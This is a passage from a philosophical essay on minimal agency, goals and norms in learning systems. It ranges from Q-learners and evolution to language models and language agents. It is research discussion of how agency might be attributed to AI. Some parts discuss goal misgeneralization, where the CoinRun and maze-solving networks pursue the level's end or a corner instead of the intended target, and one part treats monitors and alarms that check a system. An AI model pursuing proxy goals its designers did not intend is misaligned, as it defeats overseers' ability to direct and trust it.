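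The Q-learner advances because advancing led to reward in the past, whereas the model-based learner advances only while its model predicts that advancing will lead to reward. This is closer to acting for a reason, though the learner doesn't need to state the reason or consider whether it is a good one.

Psychologists similarly distinguish between habitual and goal-directed behaviour in animals. Butlin uses "goal" more broadly in his 2022 paper, so a rat that presses a lever from habit can still have a goal, and so can DQN.

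If forward search makes action for reasons possible, excluding the planner looks stranger. On the Instrumental view, a chess program that searches many moves ahead, using rules and a scoring method that its programmers supplied, would not even be a minimal agent, although DQN, which never looks ahead, would be. Butlin can reply that the program's apparent reasons are its programmers' reasons, but this relies heavily on Dretske's learning requirement, which Butlin accepts without fully defending.

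### Why some learners have only functions

Butlin connects his view to standards of success by describing selection and learning in the same terms. Both involve an entity whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs, outputs and feedback. The scheme applies to three familiar cases as follows:

| Part of the process | Natural selection | AlexNet's training | DQN's training |
|---|---|---|---|
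| Entity and its features | A population and its traits | A network and its weights | A network and its weights |
| Environment | The population's surroundings | The images and their labels | The game |
| Input | The conditions facing a generation | An image | A screen |
| Output | What the organisms' traits do | Probabilities for each category | A joystick move |
| Feedback | How many offspring organisms have | The correct label | The reward and the next screen |

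In all three cases, a feature can gain a function when feedback makes it persist because of its effects. For example, some of AlexNet's weights have the function of helping to label pandas.

To have goals, a system must also store information about how its inputs relate to the feedback that follows, and use this information to determine how to modify its features. The feedback must include the next input as well as a reward, and the rules for making changes must tend to increase the reward. When these conditions hold, we can explain an output by its contribution to reward over a whole episode. Butlin attributes the resulting goal to the system and not to one of its parts, because the whole system interacts with the environment throughout the episode.

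He intends this account of goals to be equivalent to the Instrumental view, so that all agents have goals and nothing else does. The heart has no goal because it doesn't learn which beats will lead to better results later. AlexNet's weights have functions, but AlexNet has no goal because its training never accounts for how one output affects the next input.

Requiring learning from consequences gives a clearer reason to exclude the heart than the difficult question of which movements belong to the whole animal. But the same question can arise within the brain. If a small circuit in a fox's brain learned from reward, it would have its own inputs, outputs and feedback. Butlin would want to count the fox as the agent because the fox interacts with the vole. But the circuit also interacts with the rest of the fox over an episode, and his scheme doesn't specify where to draw the agent's boundary.

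The emphasis on reward may also be too narrow. Abel and colleagues question the assumption, common in reinforcement learning, that we can understand all goals as maximising a reward signal. Butlin's wording partly allows for this, because he states the Instrumental view in terms of "a specific form of feedback" rather than reward. A creature whose goals did not correspond to any single form of feedback would still be a problem for him.

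### Unlearned behaviour

Butlin says that his view would gain support if it counted most animals as agents, but not most other organisms, populations or parts of organisms. He leaves this test to later work.

According to *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, the animals that the biologist Konrad Lorenz observed sometimes behave in stereotyped ways typical of their species, apparently without learning to. His critic Daniel Lehrman disputed Lorenz's interpretation of such behaviour but agreed that inexperienced animals show it. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. On the Instrumental view, this is not an action, however purposeful it looks, because the cuckoo didn't learn it.

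The cuckoo can still become an agent later, as it learns to find food. On this view, an animal with some instincts can be an agent, but its instinctive behaviour doesn't count as agency. An animal that never learns from the consequences of its behaviour is not an agent. Neither is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient by a fixed inherited rule, though Barandiaran and colleagues would count it as one if its metabolism influenced its swimming.

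One could include instinctive behaviour by counting selection as well as learning. Butlin seems open to this when he says that having a goal requires a history of "learning or selection of a particular kind", although the Instrumental view mentions only learning. A salmon swimming upriver produces no offspring until it reaches the spawning ground. Selection favoured the swimming because of where it led, much as Monte Carlo control credits an early move with the total reward for the episode. If that method is sensitive enough to instrumental value, it is hard to see why selection is not.

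But the scarlet gilia's colour change also benefits the plant later, when pollinators have visited and it sets seed. If selection can replace learning, the plant may qualify too, and Dretske's reason for requiring learning disappears. A defender could also require that an organism's outputs change its inputs and that it respond to the change. The salmon's swimming changes what it senses and so where it swims next, whereas the gilia may not respond to its pollinators' visits. This requirement would include the salmon and perhaps exclude the gilia, but some plant behaviour would still count as action, because a shoot that bends towards the light changes the light that reaches it and responds to that change.

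### Populations

A population changes in response to feedback, so it might seem to be a learner. Whether it is sensitive to the later effects of its outputs depends on how those effects are distributed among its members. In an invented example, a herd starts with equal numbers of greedy and restrained grazers. Each greedy animal leaves three offspring and each restrained one leaves two, so the greedy type makes up 60 per cent of the next generation and 69 per cent of the one after that. If overgrazing then cuts everyone's offspring to a third, greedy animals leave 1 each and restrained ones about 0.67. The greedy type's share keeps growing while the herd shrinks.

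Selection here resembles the learner with γ at 0. Greedy animals make conditions worse for later generations, but this harms both types equally, so it doesn't affect which one spreads. If the two types lived on separate pastures, only the descendants of greedy animals would suffer, and the restrained type could spread. So a population is sometimes sensitive to how its outputs change its later inputs.

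Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as an agent although it keeps no record of which conditions followed which outputs, so the lack of such a record would not disqualify a population either.

A better reason to exclude populations is that the process must have the function of promoting a form of feedback. Butlin notes that every real form of learning is a product of natural selection or design, so learning has functions. Natural selection tends to favour traits that increase reproduction, but nobody designed it to do so, and it did not spread by outcompeting other processes. It therefore has no function in the relevant sense, even when it is sensitive to instrumental value.

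This answer wouldn't cover the case of an engineer who bred game-playing programs by repeatedly copying the best scorers with small random changes. The selection process would have a function, because the engineer would have set it up to raise scores. The population of programs might then qualify as an agent if such breeding counts as learning.

The same requirement affects DQN, whose learning rule has the function of increasing the score because engineers designed it to do that. If a standard set by designers belongs only to them, DQN has no goal of its own on the Instrumental view.

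## Whether standards set by designers count

DQN, like a thermostat, seems to serve only other people's purposes, since a high score does nothing to keep it in existence. The general argument against artificial agency goes like this:

1. An agent's activity must answer to a standard of success that is the agent's own.
2. An artefact's standards all come from its designers or users.
3. A standard that comes from designers or users is not the artefact's own.
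4. So no artefact is an agent.

The conclusion follows only if "own" has the same meaning in steps 1 and 3, and the word has at least three meanings. A standard may originate in the system, as when someone resolves to learn the cello by age 50. It may matter to the system's continued existence, as staying below 57 degrees matters to the cell that Barandiaran and Egbert imagined. Or it may guide the system's behaviour from within, so that the system registers how well it is meeting the standard and adjusts.

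A standard can be a system's own in one way but not in another. For example, avoiding radiation matters to our survival, but we cannot guide our behavior by that standard without a detector. A salmon's behavior is guided by the goal of reaching its spawning ground, even though getting there does not keep the salmon alive.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic purpose

One version of the argument relies on continued existence. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, calls organisms intrinsically purposive because they act towards their own ends, and machines extrinsically purposive because they work towards ends useful to someone else. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner to work, but this benefits only the people who make, sell or use it. A machine as a whole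 therefore has a function, whereas in an organism only the parts do.

Thermostats and target-seeking torpedoes seem to be counterexamples, since they correct their own errors. In 1950 Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener argued that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living one, we would have to attribute the same kind of purpose to both to be consistent. Nicholson replies that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the eighteenth century, Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that ate grain and later seemed to excrete it. An examination after his death showed that the droppings were fake and had been loaded before each performance.

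Nicholson holds that a system's purpose depends on its internal organisation. An organism's own activity maintains its structure, so switching it off would destroy that structure, whereas a thermostat still exists when somebody switches it off. He concludes that a machine's makers and users set its norms and decide when it is malfunctioning, while an organism has norms it must meet to keep existing.

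Dried tardigrades are apparent exceptions to the switching-off test, because these microscopic animals can survive for years with almost no detectable metabolism. Nicholson could answer that a tardigrade's own activity prepares it for this state and that it must eventually revive to go on living. A thermostat in a drawer doesn't depend on its own activity in this way.

Nicholson doesn't object to artificial origins. If biologists built a cell from scratch and it then maintained and repaired itself, he would say that it acted according to its own norms. Step 2 would be false of this cell, because its makers would have created it without being the source of its norms. Fulda cites him for a simpler contrast, in which design determines the goals of artificial systems such as guided missiles, while naturally occurring systems determine their own. Read literally, this contrast doesn't clearly cover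 an artificial cell, whereas Nicholson's test counts the cell as having its own norms.

### Evaluating behaviour by someone else's criteria

Rafiee and Sutton (2026) make a related criticism of artificial systems in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The paper draws on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that treats perception as a skilled activity of a living body. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria come from the system or from outside.

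A supervised learner such as AlexNet cannot evaluate its own behaviour, because it cannot tell whether a label is right until someone supplies the answer. A planning program can check whether it has met a set of conditions, but usually only as a yes or no. A control system can continuously measure its distance from a target. A reinforcement learner can also evaluate a whole course of behaviour by its results, which Rafiee and Sutton count as an important part of having norms. But in all four cases, people chose the labels, conditions, target or reward.

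Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence by rewarding systems for learning itself. In an invented example, a robot's reward is the fall in its prediction error. If it practises with a ball until its error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it earns 0.2. If it watches random static on a screen, its error stays at 0.5 and it earns nothing, so it learns to prefer the ball without being told to. Rafiee and Sutton see such methods as a step towards criteria centred on the system, but not as full autonomy, which would require norms to arise from the system's own organisation.

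An engineer still decided that learning should count as success. But natural selection may have played much the same role for a fox cub, which doesn't decide to be curious. If the cub's curiosity is its own, this is because it guides the cub or helps it survive, not because the cub invented it.

Rafiee and Sutton emphasise survival, but they leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial system would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned abilities. The answer could affect whether a robot has standards of its own. Suppose a robot stores everything it has learned in memory that needs constant power. If it fails to reach its charger in time, its hardware survives but its learned abilities do not. Reaching the charger matters to the robot's continued existence if its identity depends on those abilities, but if the robot is just its hardware, reaching the charger only saves the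 owner from having to retrain it.

### Being governed by a norm

A system might constantly evaluate itself against a norm that has no authority over what it does. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, distinguishes systems that we can evaluate against norms from systems that are governed by norms. A courtroom recording and a witness may both indicate that the defendant was at the scene. We can check whether the recording is accurate, but only the witness has obligations that she can uphold or violate.

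Sarma argues that a norm can govern a system only if the system has two capacities. The first, "incommensurability", is the ability to treat some boundaries as absolute rather than as costs to weigh against benefits. The second, "apophatic responsiveness", is the ability to stop when an internal alarm signals a threat to such a boundary. The alarm must respond to the boundary, not to a comparison of expected rewards, and must interrupt the system's processing rather than just adjust it.

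She argues that the alarm cannot work by reasoning, because this would lead to a regress. Any finite system makes mistakes, so it needs a monitor. A monitor that reasons relies on the same capacities it is supposed to check, so it needs another monitor, and so on without end. Only a detector that doesn't reason, such as a watchdog timer that restarts a computer when its software hangs, can stop the regress. This is a good reason to keep an alarm separate from what it monitors. But a simple detector can fail too, like a smoke alarm with a flat battery, so it still needs to be checked.

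Sarma claims that optimisation excludes both capacities. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, needs a single score to improve, so designers have to put every value on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, 101 points of user satisfaction will outweigh it. A system that always chooses the highest-scoring output also has no way to stop, because when a penalty lowers the score of one option too far, it moves on to the next best.

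But an optimiser can respect an absolute boundary if it first discards every option that crosses it. Suppose a delivery robot can take routes worth 50, 8 or 5 points, and the 50-point route crosses a playground. If the robot subtracts 30 points for crossing a playground, it still takes that route, because 20 is more than 8. If it discards the route instead, it takes the 8-point one, however many points the playground route was worth. If every route crossed a playground, the robot would have no options left and could stop.

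Sarma calls such filters external management, and argues that no finite list of prohibitions can match a norm that applies to new situations. This is a fair criticism of how well simple filters recognise violations, but it doesn't show that an optimiser cannot have prohibitions. She also accepts that whether a non-optimising component counts as a genuine alarm is an open question for each design.

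Absolute boundaries still involve trade-offs, because the alarm needs a threshold for detecting a threat, and setting it means balancing unnecessary stops against missed violations. Sarma gives the example of a pilot who stops relying on contradictory instruments, while an autopilot flies on regardless. But the pilot must also judge how much disagreement is too much, and real autopilots can disconnect when readings conflict, as the one on Air France Flight 447 did in 2009 after ice disrupted the plane's airspeed sensors. A device can therefore have an interrupt that looks much like the one she describes without obviously being an agent.

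A deeper problem for Sarma's argument is that a system trained by optimisation need not be an optimiser when it runs. Her argument concerns systems in which maximising an objective determines every change of state. Once engineers freeze a network, its weights and inputs determine what it does, whether or not the result would have scored well in training. She makes a similar point about people, saying that natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced brains that run on their own logic and do not constantly calculate fitness, so they could include an alarm. She needs to explain why gradient descent could not also produce a system that includes one. She says that a trained disposition is by definition a weighted component of the reward function, but the disposition results from the network's weights, which the reward function shaped. Training by optimisation therefore does not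 rule out the required alarm, though this does not show that any existing network has one.

Sarma's conditions are also much stricter than minimal agency requires. Nothing suggests that a bacterium swimming towards sugar treats any boundary as absolute, so she would have to call it an instrument, even if nobody uses it as one. Stricter conditions are reasonable for her main question, which is whether AI systems can do work that requires accountability, such as medical diagnosis.

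### Selected, bred and engineered organisms

If an agent's standards had to originate in the agent, most animals would not be agents. Salmon, for example, spawn because of selection that happened before they hatched, not because they decided that they should.

Unlike natural selection, designers have intentions. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, argue that this difference doesn't determine whether a goal belongs to the designer or to the thing designed. They imagine parents who use genetics and upbringing to predispose their child to become a musician, and the child grows up wanting to be one. The parents' intentions help explain the goal, but the goal is the child's. The example shows that a designed goal need not belong to the designer. It doesn't show that a thermostat has goals, because a thermostat, unlike the child, apparently has no desires.

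People have bred dogs to herd sheep or catch rats, but a broken leg is still bad for the dog as well as inconvenient for its owner. Nicholson says that in such cases people "hijack" an organism's activity to perform additional functions for them. The organism keeps its own standards, which may conflict with its users'. For example, biologists have engineered microbes to make a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin. A cell that makes plenty of the precursor but barely grows does well by the manufacturer's standard and badly by its own, while the reverse is true of a mutant that stops making it and grows quickly.

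A thing can therefore have its own standards even if humans designed it. But the microbe's ancestors had standards before anyone altered them, whereas DQN had no such history. A defender of artificial agency needs a case in which training creates a standard that isn't simply the designers' own.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues described a possible case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward for touching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the network still avoided obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Varying the coin's position in a small share of the training levels made this less common.

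The experiment separates the designers' intention, the feedback that shaped the system, and the outcome it appears to pursue, which usually coincide in a working thermostat. The designers intended the network to collect the coin and trained it with a reward for touching the coin, but it appeared to pursue reaching the end of the level.

The designers' intention fails the test of independence from observers. Suppose a second team ran the same training but wanted a program that reached the end of each level, and used the coin only to mark the spot. The network would have the same weights and the same history, yet the first team would call it a failure when the network ran past the coin to the end of the level, and the second would call it a success. The teams would disagree because they wanted different things, as the glaciologist and the shipping firm did.

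The feedback is a fact about the network's history that both teams have to accept, even if they later change their minds about what they wanted. But this history fits two standards, touching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The game's code rewarded the network for touching the coin, which was at the end of every training level. The same problem arises for a frog whose ancestors caught flies by snapping at dark specks.

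Butlin ties goals to the form of feedback that learning promotes, so he would probably say that the network fails when it misses the coin. If the standard is instead the outcome the network now pursues, the network succeeds, but this answer risks the same mistake as redescribing the brain-injured fox's misses as hits. Neither answer makes success depend on what the designers wanted.

Another possibility is that the network only had a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles, which would produce much the same behaviour as pursuing the end of the level. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could put the end of the level on the left and see whether the network changed direction.

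In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues later looked inside a similar network, which guides a mouse through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards that corner. They found eleven channels, or groups of internal signals, that tracked the location of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing these signals.

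This is better evidence that a target guides the system from within, because the internal signals that track the target help determine the route. But the network seemed to have several goals, depending on the circumstances, which makes it harder to say when it had failed.

The argument against artificial agency therefore has a weak step whichever meaning of "own" it uses. If "own" means originating in the system, step 1 excludes most animals. If it means guiding behaviour from within, step 3 seems false of the maze network. If it means mattering to continued existence, step 3 is plausible for existing networks, but step 1 is questionable because it would exclude the salmon's journey upriver.

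### Whether artefacts have a good of their own

Organisms, unlike machines, seem to have something at stake. Acid rain is bad for a maple, even if nobody cares about the tree. According to Basl's *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, it is a "central dogma" of environmental ethics that organisms have goods of their own that deserve moral consideration, while artefacts do not.

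Basl and Sandler question the contrast by setting out how selection could give an insentient organism, such as a maple, a good of its own:

1. Selection favoured the maple's parts and processes because of their effects in its ancestors.
2. Anything whose parts and processes have this kind of history is organised towards ends.
3. Anything organised towards ends has a good of its own, because things can promote or frustrate those ends.
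4. So the maple has a good of its own.

A similar argument seems to work for a wheelbarrow. People chose the distance between its handles because of its effects, so the wheelbarrow is organised towards an end. By step 3, it has a good of its own.

Basl and Sandler consider several ways to deny that a wheelbarrow has a good of its own. Saying that only living things have one assumes what it is supposed to show. Requiring a system to respond to disturbances would not exclude computers, whose fans speed up to prevent overheating. Requiring a natural origin would exclude an artificial microbe, although removing its food would apparently harm it. They conclude that if selection gives insentient organisms a good of their own, we should accept that artefacts have one too. They hold that having a good of one's own is necessary but not sufficient for moral consideration, so their conclusion does not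 imply that we owe anything to a wheelbarrow.

Other philosophers treat the same implication as a reason to reject the argument. Moosavi discusses this as the "Problem of Scope" in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, using the example of a chef's knife. When we say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, we usually mean that this helps the knife work well, not that the knife benefits. Critics doubt that having functions gives trees interests, since it would then give knives interests too. Many of them hold that only beings capable of suffering or enjoyment have interests.

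The environmental philosopher Gary Varner tried to exclude artefacts by requiring natural selection. Moosavi objects that he does not explain why natural selection can create interests when artificial selection cannot. Clay crystals may also undergo natural selection, though few people think they have interests. She argues that the problem affects accounts that reduce functions to something else, such as a history of selection. A non-reductive account, she argues, can avoid the problem, though it has limitations.

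The dispute about interests need not affect standards of success. A knife can cut badly without this being bad for the knife, so someone who denies that functions create interests can still accept that they set standards. The dispute matters more for Bedau, who used the good of a woodpecker to explain why its search for grubs has a goal. If he took that good to come from selected functions, he would have to explain why a knife doesn't have a good too. If he held that only things that can suffer or enjoy have a good, the woodpecker would probably still have a goal, but the bacterium swimming towards sugar probably would not.

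## How the criteria classify language models and AI agents

DQN plays video games and the maze network only guides a mouse, but a language model can write a poem, play chess and then repair a computer program. People readily describe it as pursuing a different goal each time. Whether any of these goals belongs to the model depends partly on how engineers trained it, and language models are trained in quite different ways.

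### Four kinds of system

The simplest of these systems is a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how such a model works. The network receives some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the input and runs the network again. A base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions.

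A chat model starts as a base model. Engineers train it on sample conversations and then tune it with people's rankings of its replies, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. In the simplest version, people rank individual replies to individual prompts.

A third kind of system can run commands, search the web or edit files, and it learns from whole tasks, with a reward that depends on how each task turns out. Two reports from 2025 describe steps in this direction. DeepSeek trained its model R1 by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics and programming, where the reward depended mainly on the final answer and not on the reasoning behind it. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 by reinforcement learning in which the model interacted with real and simulated environments. Companies publish less about their closed models, so verdicts on particular products are provisional.

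The fourth kind is a program built around a model. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses the term "language agent" for a system that embeds a language model in a larger architecture for memory, planning, reasoning and choosing actions. Some definitions also include ordinary chatbots. The program may store notes, have the model evaluate its results, and include the evaluation in the next prompt, without changing the model's weights.

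Many products combine these features. For example, a company may put a model trained on whole tasks inside a program with a memory.

### Why Butlin excluded text predictors

In 2022 Butlin considered base models such as GPT-3 and concluded that they are not agents. He had three reasons:

- The feedback in training specifies the correct output, as it does for AlexNet. If the text says "panda", then "panda" is the right answer.
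- The model's outputs in training don't affect its later inputs. If it predicts "bear", the next passage stays the same.
- The model has no way to evaluate a sequence of outputs.

He thinks the way people use these models obscures this. When a base model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so choosing each word for what it makes possible later would be useful. But the model has not been trained to do this.

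Some translation programs use beam search to compare several possible sentences before producing one. Butlin doesn't count this as agency, because the whole sentence is the output and the program doesn't choose it for its effect on future inputs. A base model might also learn to consider which words could follow a candidate word, but it still wouldn't be an agent if it did this only to improve its prediction of the next word.

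His argument differs from the common complaint that a language model "just predicts the next word". Millière and Buckner call that complaint the "redescription fallacy", because it treats a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), discuss a network that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, without seeing the rules or the board. Researchers could work out from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Training on prediction had apparently given the network a representation of the board. But a network can represent a game without trying to win, and this one mainly learned which moves were legal.

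Butlin can therefore accept that base models represent a great deal. He calls their predictive ability a crucial step on one route to agency. A chatbot that could predict how a user would respond, evaluate the possible states of the conversation and choose its replies accordingly would be taking instrumental actions.

Base models learn from people who were pursuing goals, but this doesn't show that the models learn to pursue goals too, as a critic might argue. If a model continues the record of a chess game with a strong move, the move does serve the purpose of winning. People wrote such moves down because they were useful, but the model, like the supervised mimic of DQN, learned them only because they were in its training data.

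### Ratings of single replies

Tuning a language model on single replies looks like a bandit problem if the whole reply counts as one output. The model receives a prompt, gives a reply and gets a rating, and the next prompt does not depend on the reply. Butlin holds that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents.

The comparison changes if each token counts as an output, because each token alters the input for the next. Suppose a model can begin its answer to a calculation with either the result or the working. (The figures here and in the next example are invented.) It is right 60 per cent of the time if it begins with the result, and 90 per cent if it begins with the working. If 80 per cent of the answers in its training text begin with the result, text prediction will teach it to do the same about 80 per cent of the time. Tuning that rewards correct answers is sensitive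 to instrumental value within a reply, so it will instead teach the model to begin with the working, although the opening words are not themselves rewarded.

Tuning a language model on ratings of single replies isn't sensitive to what happens after each reply. Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. If the model guesses what the user means, its reply gets an average rating of 0.6 and the conversation ends. If the model asks a question instead, that reply gets only 0.4 because it doesn't solve the user's problem, but the user's answer leads to a second reply rated 0.9, and the two ratings add up to 1.3. Tuning on single replies still favours the guess, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. At the level of whole replies, the model learns like the Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.

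Human raters might rate the question highly because they foresee that it will help later. The model would then learn to ask, but only the raters' judgement would have been sensitive to that later benefit.

On the Instrumental view, a model tuned in this way can therefore have the goal of producing a good reply, but not the goal of having a good conversation. Such an agent is strange, but the theory gives no reason to require a longer episode. A simple Q-learner can count as an agent even if its game lasts only three moves.

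### Training on whole tasks

None of Butlin's three reasons applies to a model that learns from the outcomes of long tasks. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program and gets a reward only if the program works at the end. Running the tests doesn't repair the program, but the error message shows which file to change. The feedback doesn't identify which command was correct, running the tests affects what the model reads next, and the reward depends on the result of the whole sequence of commands.

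DeepSeek's method for R1 shows how a reward at the end can affect earlier steps. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

A = (r − m) / d

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt scores about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable.

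The method can reward a pointless step that happens to occur in a successful attempt, but over many attempts helpful steps tend to get more credit than unhelpful ones. In this respect the method resembles Monte Carlo control, which Butlin counts as sufficient for agency. The Instrumental view therefore implies that a model trained on whole tasks in this way is an agent.

It is less clear how much of the model's behaviour counts as action, because it learned most of its language and much of its programming from text prediction. If, for example, it could repair 60 per cent of faulty programs before reinforcement learning and 70 per cent afterwards, the reward might have contributed little to many of its successful repairs. Butlin thinks systems become agents gradually, so he could call the model an agent to a limited extent.

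DeepSeek also produced a real counterpart to the supervised mimic by training several smaller models to imitate examples prepared with R1, without further reinforcement learning. If a small model solves a problem by the same steps as R1, then on the Instrumental view R1's steps can count as actions but the small model's cannot, provided the small model has had no other training of the right kind.

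Imitation is harder to distinguish from reinforcement when a model imitates its own successes. Suppose a model runs the tests first in half of its attempts, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time when it does and 20 per cent when it doesn't. If the engineers keep only the successful attempts, then out of every 100 they keep 40 that began with the tests and 10 that did not, so 80 per cent of the examples begin with the tests. Once the model has learned to match these examples, a second round raises that share to about 94 per cent.

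Each adjustment to the weights is ordinary supervised learning, but the whole loop makes an early step more likely because of its later results. Butlin's definition refers to a process that includes learning, so he could count the whole loop as that process. He would then have to explain why a model can become an agent by copying its own successes but not by copying another model's. One possible reason is that only in the first case did the model's own behaviour produce the consequences that changed it, but this seems a small difference if the two models began as near duplicates.

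### Programs that learn by taking notes

Butlin returned to the subject in "The agency in language agents". According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it isn't obvious that language agents are agents, because they choose their outputs by querying a language model. The article responds to the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some of these systems may have beliefs, desires and wellbeing.

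Both sides discuss a 2023 program that simulates a small town with 25 characters. The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe how it works. For each character, the program gives a language model a prompt containing a biography, current goals, recent observations and relevant memories, and the model generates the character's next action. The program carries out that action in the virtual town and stores the resulting observations. It also periodically prompts the model to draw general conclusions from the character's memories. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event.

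According to the slides, Butlin's revised criterion is that something is an agent if and only if it can produce outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. A system has this sensitivity if it modifies itself in response to information about goals, and so becomes more likely to produce outputs that serve those goals over several steps. One lucky change is not enough, and neither is success that comes entirely from the designers' knowledge.

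The modification doesn't have to change the language model's weights. Suppose a program fails to download a file because it hasn't logged in. It prompts its language model to diagnose the failure, stores the answer "log in first", and succeeds on the next attempt. The same model would have failed again without the note, so the program as a whole has learned from the consequences of its actions.

According to the slides, Butlin reaches these verdicts:

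- A chatbot without fine-tuning is a borderline case.
- A chatbot tuned by reinforcement learning on human feedback is an agent, but its sensitivity to instrumental value is at the level of tokens, because its training concerns single prompts and not whole conversations.
- The characters in the simulated town are agents, because memory, reflection and explicit goals allow them to learn systematically.
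- Reflexion, a program designed to evaluate its own attempts and use the results, is clearly an agent.

The first verdict is softer than his view in 2022, when he simply denied that base models were agents. This newer verdict depends on "in-context learning", in which a model adapts to information in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, if the prompt lists earlier moves in a game and their scores, the model may choose a better next move. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research that found similarities between this process and ideal statistical inference. It is unclear whether the process is systematic enough to give a base model the required sensitivity, and its effects usually disappear when the conversation ends.

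A stricter standard would require experience to change a system's goals as well as its methods. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment, and influence all three in turn. They conclude that language models are not yet agents, but consider memory architectures a possible route to agency. This standard may be too strict for minimal agency, since a simple animal could keep the same few goals all its life.

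### Goals without desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents plausibly have desires on most leading theories of the mind. They add a condition to exclude puppets. A marionette might move just as a person with desires would, but the puppeteer's beliefs about its movements explain each one. Language agents meet this condition because no designer has beliefs about each thing they do.

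According to the slides, Butlin accepts that language agents represent their goals, which takes them a step closer to having desires than systems like DQN, whose goals are only implicit in their rewards. But he denies that representing a goal is enough for a desire. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man whose inner state makes him turn on every radio he finds. The man sees nothing good about turning on radios, and the state is unconnected to his other concerns. Butlin thinks this man has no reason to turn on radios, and that something similar may be missing in language agents.

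He suggests two further conditions for desire. First, the system must choose its actions by practical reasoning, whose standard of success is whether an action helps to achieve an objective. Second, it must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent, for example through a common reward signal or through frustration when they conflict. The characters in the simulated town fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories. Whether they meet the first depends on whether the language model learned in training to respond to a stated goal with outputs that serve it, or only to imitate people who do so.

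The disagreement is therefore about desire, not minimal agency. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument relies on desires because some theories hold that a being's wellbeing depends on whether it gets what it desires. Minimal agency does not require desire, since the man who turns on radios is doing something that can succeed or fail even if he has no reason to do it.

### Individuality, norms and asymmetry

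The self-maintenance account gives a very different verdict. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and self-generated norms that Barandiaran had helped to set out in 2009. They conclude that language models fail two of the three and partly fail the other:

- A language model is not an individual in the required sense, because it is not the product of its own activity and its activity doesn't even directly affect it.
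- It has no norms of its own, because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals.
- It partly fails to be the active source of its interactions, because it neither starts nor sustains them.

A bacterium uses the sugar it finds to rebuild itself. Answering a question doesn't change a chat model's weights, and the model would exist just as securely if nobody asked it anything. Although good answers can attract customers whose payments keep the servers running, the company maintains this causal circle, just as it does when sales keep a popular make of wheelbarrow in production. Neither product regulates its own part in the circle.

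Barandiaran and Almendros propose that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. Its tasks have the structure of purposeful activity although it has no purpose of its own. If a user asks for a travel plan, for example, the reply puts the flight before the hotel because it has to serve the traveller's purpose.

The objection about asymmetry is weaker for newer systems. A program that works on a task for several hours determines many of its own inputs through which files it opens and which commands it runs. A person still has to start the program, but a mother bird may also start a chick's first flight by pushing it out of the nest, and the chick still does the flying.

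Having a memory also meets part of the objection about individuality, because a program's notes change what it does next. But unlike a cell's membrane, the notes don't decay when the system they belong to stops working. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to what the model did, but engineers and their machines make the changes and keep the model running. Neither kind of system is an individual under the 2009 definition.

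That definition also allows self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, such as habits. A chatbot's cheerful character might qualify during a conversation, because each cheerful reply becomes part of the next input and makes another more likely. This is the most promising way to find an individual in a language model. But inactivity does not threaten the character, because the text of the conversation remains available even if nobody adds to it.

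Better training is therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement with Butlin. A model could become very good at learning from consequences and still not need to act in order to persist. Butlin would count such a model as an agent, while a self-maintenance theorist would consider it a skilful automaton.

### Degrees of agency and unity of purpose

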